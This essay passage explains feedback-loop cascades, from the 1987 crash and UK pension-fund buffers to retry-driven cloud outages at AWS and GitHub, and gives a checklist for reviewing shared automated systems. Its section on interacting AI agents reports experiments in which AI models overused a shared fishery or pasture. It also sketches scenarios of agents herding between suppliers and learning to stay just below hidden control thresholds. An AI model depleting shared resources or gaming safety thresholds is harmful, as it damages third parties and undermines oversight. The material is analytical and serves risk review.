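This formula should use the price impact expected under stress. A ceiling leaves some investors without protection, and a regulator has to decide which ones. It is also easy to evade. A fund that cannot buy portfolio insurance can place stop-loss orders or buy a put from a bank, and the ceiling will not limit the resulting sales unless it also covers those orders and puts.

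A cap on a seller's share of trading volume slows the selling. Portfolio insurers sold about $5.8 billion of stock and futures on 19 October 1987. The two markets together normally traded $20.6 billion a day, so a cap at 10 percent of normal volume would have allowed about $2.1 billion. Actual volume that day was roughly $40 billion, and a cap at 10 percent of that would have allowed $4 billion. Because volume rises in a panic, a cap tied to current volume allows more selling just when it should limit it. The program behind the large sale of May 2010 had this flaw.

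Either cap leaves a balance unsold, and its value may fall below the owner's floor before it can be sold. Others may also rush to get out before the limit is reached. Some American private credit funds, which lend to companies and allow withdrawals once a quarter, typically cap those withdrawals at 5 percent of the fund. The Bank of England reports that these caps have mostly worked as intended, but they can encourage investors to ask for their money early.

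Two episodes in the gilt market suggest that the speed of selling matters. In spring 2026, during the conflict in the Middle East, hedge funds sold about twice as many gilts as insurers and pension funds had sold in the 2022 crisis before the Bank stepped in. The 2022 sales came within a week and overwhelmed the market, while the hedge funds sold over a month and trading stayed orderly. The difference in volume somewhat overstates the contrast, because the hedge funds' gilts were less sensitive to interest rates. Adjusted for that sensitivity, they sold only about 1.25 times as much. Pension funds, insurers and asset managers were also willing to buy in 2026.

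### Why many firms can still sell as one

Varied triggers reduce the amount sold at any one point in a fall. If the triggers are evenly spaced and impact is linear,

κ = total price fall that all the sales would cause ÷ range of price falls over which the triggers lie

Suppose the sales would lower the price by 8 percentage points in total, and their triggers lie between falls of 5 and 15 percent. Then κ is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. If the triggers lie between 5 and 21 percent, κ is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5. If every trigger is at exactly 5 percent, a fall of that size sets off all the sales at once, and the market ends up 13 percent down.

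A thousand firms with the same trigger produce the same jump as one firm that manages all the money, because the number of firms does not appear in the formula. The number of AI models likewise makes no difference when the agents they advise have identical risk rules. This is why having ten equal providers did not help in Kohli's simulated market, while varying the risk settings cut losses by about half. Using different models helps if they respond differently to the same fall.

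Varying the triggers forces some owners to sell sooner than they would like and others to accept larger losses. It also offers no protection in a very deep fall, which eventually reaches every trigger.

British pension schemes show how the risk of many investors selling together can return after a reform. The Pensions Regulator's *Market oversight* (2025) counts 2,429 schemes that use LDI, the strategy at the center of the 2022 crisis. Five managers run over 80 percent of the money. To raise cash faster in an emergency, 85 percent of these schemes have now agreed in advance which assets to sell, most often bonds or diversified growth funds. A rise in gilt yields could therefore make many of them sell the same assets at once. The regulator suggests a wider range of assets and less rigid plans, though it recognizes that schemes still need to raise cash quickly.

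### Cash held against forced sales

A fund with a buffer can meet losses without selling until the buffer runs out, so prices must fall further before a cascade can start. After that, the fund sells as much for each 1 percent fall as it would have without a buffer.

LDI funds measure their buffers as the rise in gilt yields that would use up their capital, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). For example, suppose a fund has £30 million of capital and holds £90 million of gilts that lose about 20 percent of their value for each percentage-point rise in yields. It loses about £18 million when yields rise by one point, so its capital runs out after a rise of 30 ÷ 18, or about 1.67 points (167 basis points). The Pensions Regulator estimated that the typical buffer before October 2022 was about 150 basis points.

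In March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended a minimum of around 250. The Bank of England's *Bank staff paper* (2023) builds this number from two parts:

| Part | What it covers | Basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Five-day rises in yields as large as all but 0.2% of those in the past ten years | About 80 |
| Systemic | A five-day rise expected once in 100 years | About 170 |

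Both parts use five days because pension schemes get that long to send their LDI funds more money. A scheme that needs longer has to hold a larger buffer. The Pensions Regulator adopted the standard in April 2023 and added a further buffer for daily price changes. By January 2024, funds were asking for new money while they could still survive a rise in yields of 300 to 400 basis points, according to The Pensions Regulator (2024).

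A fund may use its minimum buffer in a crisis and rebuild it later. If this were not allowed, a fund holding only the minimum would have to sell gilts or find cash as soon as yields rose, and the buffer would give no protection.

The fund in the example would need £45 million of capital to survive a rise of 250 basis points, £15 million more than it has. If that extra £15 million could earn 2 percentage points more elsewhere, holding it as a buffer costs £0.3 million a year. Breeden argued in *The building blocks of resilience* that the schemes benefit from buffers too, because a fund without one loses its protection against interest rates when the scheme most needs it. But a fund that weighs only its own losses will still hold too little capital, because its forced sales also hurt other gilt holders.

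The LDI funds came through spring 2026 without trouble. The buffers probably helped, but it was a mild test. Long-term yields rose less than in 2022. Between 27 February and 9 March, non-bank investors had to pay only about £0.4 billion on interest rate contracts that had lost value, compared with around £13 billion in 2022. The LDI market had also shrunk, from about £1.5 trillion at the end of 2021 to £0.7 trillion in March 2025.

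A buffer sized from past data fails when the shock is larger than anything in that data. Before the week of the 2022 crisis, the largest daily rise in 30-year gilt yields since 2000 had been 29 basis points. That week, yields rose by more than 35 basis points on two separate days. Buffers can also fail for administrative reasons. Among the 1,315 schemes that had not fully delegated their decisions, 331 had four or fewer people authorized to sign an instruction, and 285 had not checked their list of signatories since 2021.

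### Margin that does not jump

When prices fall, rising margin requirements cause more selling. In March 2020, when the pandemic set off a rush for cash, the initial margin that British clearinghouses required rose by about 31 percent, to £58 billion. Average daily payments of variation margin were about five times their January and February level.

Variation margin covers losses that have already happened, so a clearinghouse can't postpone it without leaving the traders who gained unpaid. Initial margin covers possible future losses, and a clearinghouse that sets it higher in calm markets has less reason to raise it later. The futures dealer in the earlier example had to cut its position from 300 contracts to 100 when the margin on each rose from $5,000 to $15,000. At a steady $10,000, the dealer would hold 150 contracts throughout and would not have to sell because of a margin change.

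The steady margin halves what the dealer can hold on ordinary days, so everyday trading becomes more expensive. If prices move further than $10,000 per contract covers, the clearinghouse is also exposed to losses and may have to raise the margin after all.

British rules on this are still unfinished. Final rules on clearinghouses' capital and margin are due in 2027, according to *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans* (Wraight, 2026). *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Bank is considering minimum collateral requirements and wider use of clearinghouses for the gilt-secured loans that hedge funds rely on. The Bank plans to publish its preferred package in the first half of 2027. The need for such rules is growing, as the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for November cites market intelligence that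 hedge funds reducing their borrowing had helped push up French government bond yields.

### The Federal Reserve in October 1987

If private buffers run out, only a central bank can supply enough cash. Before American markets opened on Tuesday 20 October 1987, the Federal Reserve issued a one-sentence statement affirming its "readiness to serve as a source of liquidity". According to Carlson, it also bought government securities, which put cash into the banking system and lowered the overnight interest rate between banks from over 7.5 percent on Monday to about 7 percent on Tuesday. Its officials urged banks to keep lending to securities firms.

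Bank loans helped brokers and market makers pay margin while they waited for their gains, and the clearinghouses needed that margin to pay traders whose positions had gained. The Federal Reserve supported both the borrowers and the clearinghouses through the banks, which carried the risk that a broker would fail.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms credited the intervention with providing confidence and liquidity. The intervention did not reduce the insurers' selling, and the Dow lost its opening gain by noon. It affected the loop gain mainly by keeping the price impact, κ, from getting worse. If market makers had lost their credit and liquidity had halved, κ would have doubled.

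The usual objection to rescue is that it encourages funds to take more risk. Suppose the LDI fund that can buy a buffer for £0.3 million a year would otherwise lose £10 million in a forced sale once every 25 years. That loss averages £0.4 million a year, so the buffer is worth buying. If the fund expects a central bank to prevent half of the loss, the average drops to £0.2 million and the buffer costs more than it saves. When many funds go without a buffer for this reason, more of them will have to sell in the next crisis.

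Portfolio insurance shrank after the Federal Reserve's rescue in 1987. But the Fed had kept payments moving and left the insured funds with their losses, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of a rescue that supports the sellers themselves. The Bank of England's gilt purchases in 2022 came closer to such a rescue, because they raised the price of the gilts that liability-driven investment (LDI) funds had to sell.

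The Bank has since created a facility that lends against gilts instead of buying them. In a severe gilt crisis, insurers, pension funds and LDI funds that have signed up could use it to borrow cash for a short time. They would have to repay the loans, and they cannot count on getting them, because the Bank decides whether to open the facility. Together with a compulsory buffer, these terms weaken the incentive to rely on rescue. However, the facility would not lend directly to hedge funds, which were the large sellers of 2026.

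### Bringing a loop gain of 0.8 down to 0.5

Suppose investors holding 8 percent of the market follow a rule to sell 2 percent of their stock for each 1 percent fall in prices, and selling 1 percent of the market lowers prices by 5 percent. Then κ is 0.08 × 2 × 5, or 0.8, and bad news that would lower prices by 4 percent on its own leads to a fall of 20 percent. If κ were 0.5, the same news would lead to a fall of 8 percent. The table shows how far each measure would have to go by itself.

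| Measure | What has to change | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption limit | Share of the market under the rule | 8% | 5% |
| Gentler rule | Multiplier in the portfolio insurance formula | 3 | 2.25 |
| Varied triggers | Range of price falls over which the rules sell | Present width | 1.6 times as wide |
| Slower execution | Part of each required sale made the same day | 100% | 62.5% |
| Cash buffers | Part of the rule-followers' money that still has to sell | 100% | 62.5% |
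| Announced sales | Uninformed investors who know that a rule is selling | 0% | 2.5% |
| Standing buyers | Extra purchases per 1% fall, as a share of the market | 0% | 0.06% |
| Outside liquidity | Price fall per 1% of the market sold | 5% | 3.1% |

Announcing sales looks like the easiest measure, but its figure is the least certain because it comes from the earlier example of hidden selling, in which almost nobody else was willing to buy. Slower execution lowers κ only for that day, and prices still fall later unless new buyers have arrived by then.

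The small percentages in the table represent large purchases. American stocks were worth $3.5 trillion before trading began on 19 October 1987, so 0.06 percent of the market was $2.1 billion. Over a fall of 8 percent, buyers would need almost $17 billion, while the New York specialists had at most $3 billion.

All these figures assume linear impact, meaning that the price fall is proportional to the amount sold. If impact instead follows the square root of the amount sold, cutting sales by 37.5 percent reduces the price fall they cause by only 21 percent. Reducing the price fall by 37.5 percent would require cutting sales by 61 percent. This favors measures that improve liquidity over those that restrict selling.

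Several modest measures can replace one drastic one, because the terms multiply. Cutting each of the three terms by 15 percent lowers κ from 0.8 to 0.49 (0.8 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). But if liquidity then halves in a crisis, κ rises to 0.98, and the 4 percent fall from bad news would in practice keep growing until the sellers ran out of stock. To keep κ at 0.5 even then, each term would have to be about a third lower than at the start.

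## Applying the method to automated decisions outside trading

An analyst can calculate a loop gain for a system that has no prices or sellers. The 1987 pattern can appear elsewhere if four conditions hold at the same time:

- Many automated decision-makers act without coordinating.
- They use the same resource or respond to the same signal.
- Their responses make the resource scarcer or the signal worse.
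- The reserves that absorb the extra demand are small or slow to arrive.

The portfolio insurers of October 1987 met all four conditions. Home thermostats don't meet the third. Millions of them may switch on in the same cold spell, but each heater warms its own room and then turns off.

The same mistake in many places is not a cascade either. If a hundred hospitals use one AI model that misreads a certain kind of scan, many patients may suffer, but an error at one hospital doesn't make an error at another more likely. Correcting the model stops further errors, whereas the harm from a cascade can continue after someone has corrected the original fault.

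### A service that stays overloaded

Suppose an online service can handle 1,000 requests a second. If more arrive, it wastes capacity managing them and handles only 600, and the rest fail. Normal demand is 800 a second. The programs that send the requests follow the sensible rule of retrying a failed request once, a second later. Then demand rises to 1,100 requests for one second.

| | First attempts | Retries | Total load | Handled |
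|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 800 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Surge | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 | 600 |
| 1 second later | 800 | 500 | 1,300 | 600 |
| 2 seconds later | 800 | 431 | 1,231 | 600 |
| 3 seconds later | 800 | 410 | 1,210 | 600 |
| Eventually | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 600 |

The load settles where

load = 800 + 800 × (1 − 600 ÷ load)

The expression in brackets is the share of requests that fail. At a load of 1,200, that share is one half, so 400 of the 800 first attempts fail. Those 400 return as retries, which keeps the load at 1,200. The surge lasted one second, but the overload continues until someone intervenes. Without retries, the load would have dropped back to 800 and the service would have recovered at once.

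The overload lasts because failures cause retries and the retries keep the service in its slower state. Retries would not have sustained it if the service had kept handling 1,000 requests a second during the surge. Only 100 requests would have failed, and the service could have handled the next second's load of 900.

The service can settle into either of two states, just as the market could settle at either of two prices. At a load of 1,200, one extra request causes only about a third of an extra retry in the next second, so small disturbances die out. An engineer who measured the loop gain during the outage would find it well below one, but this would show only that the bad state is stable.

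Whether the service can get stuck in overload depends on how close normal demand is to its limit. With normal demand below about 714 requests a second, it would recover from any brief surge by itself. Between 714 and 1,000, it works perfectly until a surge comes, then stays overloaded after the surge ends. The operator can't tell which range the service is in from the everyday failure rate, because it is zero in both.

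Several remedies work in this example, and they resemble those for markets. Turning away 100 of the 800 new requests each second brings the load below 1,000 by the third second, as long as the rejected users don't try again. Capping total retries at, for example, 10 percent of first attempts would hold the load at 880. Limiting retries per user doesn't help, since the users here already retry only once.

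Waiting longer before a retry helps only if the waits differ. If every program waited ten seconds, the 500 retries would arrive together every ten seconds and overload the service each time. If the retries were spread evenly over ten seconds, they would add only 50 requests a second to the normal 800.

### What cloud outages have in common with the crash

Computer scientists call an overload that outlasts its cause a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 apparent cases at 11 organizations, most of them found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. Retries kept more than half of these failures going, and engineers had to reduce the load directly to end more than half. At least 4 of 15 major outages over about a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, were metastable failures. In a simple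 example from the paper's conference slides, a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second is receiving 700. Its capacity drops to 600 and then fully recovers, but by then retries have doubled the load to 1,400, so the overload continues.

These counts come from outages bad enough for a company to publish a report, and some of the reports were vague about what kept the failure going. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary faults turn into metastable failures. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, employees of a large cloud provider write that standard safeguards prevent or contain the vast majority of failures. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) likewise describes metastability as rare, but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

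Operators often choose to run in the vulnerable range because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90 percent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Pension funds similarly bought more shares because they had portfolio insurance.

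Brooker (2021) points out that retries lower the everyday error rate, so a team that watches only that rate will keep adding them, even though they can turn a small outage into a long one. Estimating price impact from calm markets misleads analysts in much the same way.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is a symptom of these failures, which they trace to "sins of composition", in which each part of a system responds to a shock by stabilizing itself and so destabilizes another part. This resembles the Task Force's account of the insurers, whose individual plans were sound.

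They simulated a server that could process 35 requests per time step, with a normal load of 30 and a retry every four steps for each unanswered request. The server recovered after a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog grew without limit. Making clients wait longer after each failure prevented this, as did serving first attempts before retries, which didn't require the extra waiting. In the example with 800 requests, serving first attempts first would cut the load from 1,200 to 1,000, which is just low enough. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also describe a failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, so a reviewer who looks only for overload may miss the feedback loop.

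AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure that began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, at the company's data centers in northern Virginia. Two copies of a program that updates internet addresses interfered with each other and left a blank address for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but by then a second failure had developed.

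AWS rents out virtual computers that run on its physical servers. A management system must hold a current "lease" on each server before it can start new virtual computers there, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28, three hours after the original fault was repaired, every server had a lease again.

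Automatic health checks, intended as a safety device, then made the problem worse. They tested new machines before their network connections were ready, wrongly marked some healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Removing and restoring equipment overloaded the checking system, which led to more removals. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the healthy equipment returned to service. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity this mechanism can remove and will regularly test recovery from the lease failure.

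### AI agents that share an environment

AWS's account of that outage mentions no AI agents. They played an indirect part in outages at GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. In its availability report for May, GitHub (2026) attributed its rapid traffic growth in large part to AI-assisted programming and AI agents. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that the number of saved code changes rose from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion a month in August.

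On 17 August a new peak in GitHub's traffic overwhelmed part of one data center. Errors in some services then set off a retry loop in the software that called them, and engineers had to stop it before they could safely restore traffic. The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. Nine days later, a burst of events pushed a shared database past what GitHub (2026) calls its "tipping point" in its August report. There was no automatic circuit breaker, so staff set limits by hand, but the first limits were slightly too high to protect the database. GitHub has since adopted overall retry budgets and varied waiting times, and it plans to add an automatic breaker. It reports that agents helped to fill the service's spare capacity, but doesn't say that their decisions drove the retries.

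Beyond such outages, most of the literature on interacting agents consists of experiments and scenarios. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, of which destabilizing dynamics is the closest to the 1987 pattern. One of its cases comes from a real market, German gas stations that used pricing software. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose by roughly 36 percent after the stations adopted the software. Prices there stayed high instead of collapsing, so the case shows that algorithms can affect one another but is not evidence of a cascade.

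*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes something closer to a cascade. In one scenario, many customers use AI agents to choose an insurer or energy supplier. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it. The surge in demand leads it to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too.

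Suppose three suppliers each serve 300 agents and have capacity for 400. If all 900 agents order from the cheapest supplier, it must refuse 500 of them. If only a tenth of the agents reconsider on any day, the cheapest supplier gains 60 on the first day. It then serves 360 and has time to adjust its price before it runs out of capacity.

Reid and colleagues suggest limiting such swings with compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its purchase, and with monitoring that can slow or pause switching in stages. Giving every agent the same delay might only postpone the rush, as with the programs that all waited ten seconds. It could also make the swings larger, because agents would act on older prices. Delays of different lengths would be safer, as would a delay that suppliers used to add capacity.

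Reid and colleagues also discuss agents that use up a shared resource, such as a daily allowance of paid requests. Some experimental evidence comes from GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and co-authors in which AI models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) reports that only the most advanced of 15 models sustained the resource at all, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 percent of cases. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, so the percentage is weak evidence about current agents.

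Darius and colleagues identify 17 risks, partly from two scenarios. In an electricity market, some trading programs buy after a favorable forecast, others buy because the price is rising, and news of the rise brings in more buyers until the price crashes. In a welfare system, one agency's software labels some people as high risk and other agencies' software adopts the label. After repeated checks, those people apply for less help. The system then treats the drop in applications as a drop in need, and budgets shrink. The second scenario builds on real harm done by automated welfare systems, including SyRI in the Netherlands and Robodebt in Australia, but its chain of AI agents reinforcing one another is hypothetical.

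| Case | Kind of evidence | What feeds the loop | Part played by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Documented outage | Expired lease renewals return to the queue | None reported |
| GitHub, 17 August 2026 | Documented outage | Software repeats failed requests | Added to traffic growth |
| Shared fishery or pasture | Experiment with AI models | Each agent takes more than the resource can replace | Make the decisions |
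| Agents switching supplier | Scenario | Mass orders change the price that agents respond to | Would make the decisions |
| Electricity trading | Scenario | Purchases raise the price and attract more purchases | Would make most of the decisions |
| Welfare risk labels | Scenario based on real harm | People's withdrawal looks like lower need | Would make and share the assessments |

The gap between the first two rows and the last three partly reflects how companies use agents today. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 few organizations were deliberately connecting agents to one another, apart from coding agents that delegate parts of a task. Because the conditions for an incident have seldom existed, the lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety, and it is no evidence that cascades will become common once those conditions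 exist.

### Where the market analogy breaks down

Some people object that comparisons with finance mislead. Darius and colleagues write that other fields probably will not collapse in the way a whole financial system does. Markets have a public price, an exchange that can halt trading, and buyers drawn in by low prices. A reviewer who assumes that a hospital or a power grid has equivalents may recommend a control that cannot work there.

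Everyone in a market can see at once from a share's price that something is wrong, even if they can't see why. When a program's request fails, the program gets information only about that request. During the AWS outage, monitoring detected the faulty health checks 82 minutes after some customers' connections had begun to fail. The welfare scenario has a worse problem than delay, because falling applications look like good news. Officials who cut the budget in response would be making a mistake like that of investors in 1987 who took hidden selling for a sign of bad news, but they would have no later price from which to discover the error.

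Halting is also harder than in trading. Suspending an electricity market does not stop homes and factories from using power. A hospital cannot turn patients away for 15 minutes while its software recovers, and a welfare office that stops all decisions may leave people without money for food. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents work across several platforms, no single operator can stop a cascade, and an operator that tried might lack legal protection for the interruption it caused.

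Prioritizing urgent work is often better than stopping everything. During the same outage, AWS held back background jobs in Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs, so that requests needing an immediate answer could go first. A hospital could likewise suspend automated scheduling of routine appointments and keep emergency care running under human control. The reviewer then has to check whether enough staff are available to do that work, and for how long.

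Buyers may be the hardest feature of a market to replace in other settings. A low share price can attract money from people who had no part in the crash, but overcrowding in an emergency department doesn't attract extra doctors. Suppose several hospitals use software that sends ambulances elsewhere once their beds are nearly full. Each diversion fills the next hospital sooner, and no hospital gains by offering to take more patients.

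Many cloud services add machines automatically when load rises, but these reserves can depend on the system that is failing. When AWS could not start new virtual computers, services that needed more of them to recover had to wait. Similarly, portfolio insurers were wrong to treat the buyers of futures as separate from the buyers of stock.

A reviewer may also blame feedback when the main problem is a lack of capacity. GitHub's chief technology officer described both of its main August outages as capacity failures at their core. In the retry example, a service that could handle 1,250 requests a second before slowing down would have recovered without a change to any retry rule. A reviewer should compare the cost of that extra capacity with the cost of controlling the feedback loop.

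The objection is right about remedies and numbers, but it is weaker against the method. The retry example contains no price, buyer or exchange, yet asking the same questions still shows why the service gets stuck. Software engineers also reached much the same account by studying their own outages. People in other fields can use the same procedure of tracing responses, measuring them under stress and looking for a second resting state, but they have to decide separately for each field whether a halt would help.

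Even a control that carries over may need different settings. American stock exchanges publish the levels at which they halt trading, but Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds that protect a shared resource, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. Hiding them would prevent one kind of manipulation but make it harder for honest users to plan for a halt.

### Checks for a reviewer

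The checks are listed in the order they are carried out, because the later ones use the results of the earlier ones. A written assurance is not enough to pass any of them.

1. Find out which automated decision-makers use the same resource or signal, including those that other organizations run. Satisfactory evidence is a list drawn from access or transaction records that accounts for nearly all the activity. A list of declared AI agents would miss ordinary programs, which caused the retries at GitHub.

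2. Trace how one decision-maker's response affects the next. For every link, the operator should be able to show a recorded example with the trigger, the action, the effect and the delay between them. If the responses don't make the shared signal or resource worse, this kind of cascade cannot occur, and the reviewer can turn to other risks.

3. Measure the response under stress. The operator should provide results from a past incident or a deliberate overload, using the capacity that remained at the time. In the retry example, that means 600 requests a second instead of 1,000.

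4. Look for a second resting state. The best evidence is a series of tests in which engineers apply a brief shock, remove it and leave the system alone. They should repeat this with larger shocks, at the highest normal demand, until the system fails to recover or they have passed the largest shock it is likely to meet.

5. Test the decision-makers together. Reid and colleagues note that no single organization can do this alone when several share an environment, so the evidence should come from a joint test. If the others refuse, simulated versions of their agents are the next best thing, and the results should cover a wide range of assumptions about how those agents behave.

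6. Check that the reserves are independent. Spare machines, staff, beds or cash should still be available when the shared system fails. A satisfactory test disconnects that system and records how much help arrives, and how quickly.

7. Identify who can slow or stop the system. The evidence is a recent drill showing who acted, how long it took and that the control worked without the agents' cooperation. Where several platforms are involved, there should also be a signed agreement on who may act first.

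8. Find out whom a stop would harm. The operator should have run the manual or reduced service for at least as long as a stop might last, and recorded which people had to wait or went without. If nobody can run that service safely, the plan should slow the automated system or give priority to urgent cases instead of stopping it.

9. Rehearse the restart. A good record shows staff clearing a realistic backlog and bringing demand back in steps without causing a second overload. AWS had no such procedure for its lease failure.

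10. Repeat the tests when conditions change. The reviewer should see results dated after the latest change of model, instructions or retry rules, and at the current level of demand. GitHub's monthly code changes doubled in about four months, so an annual test could have missed most of the growth.
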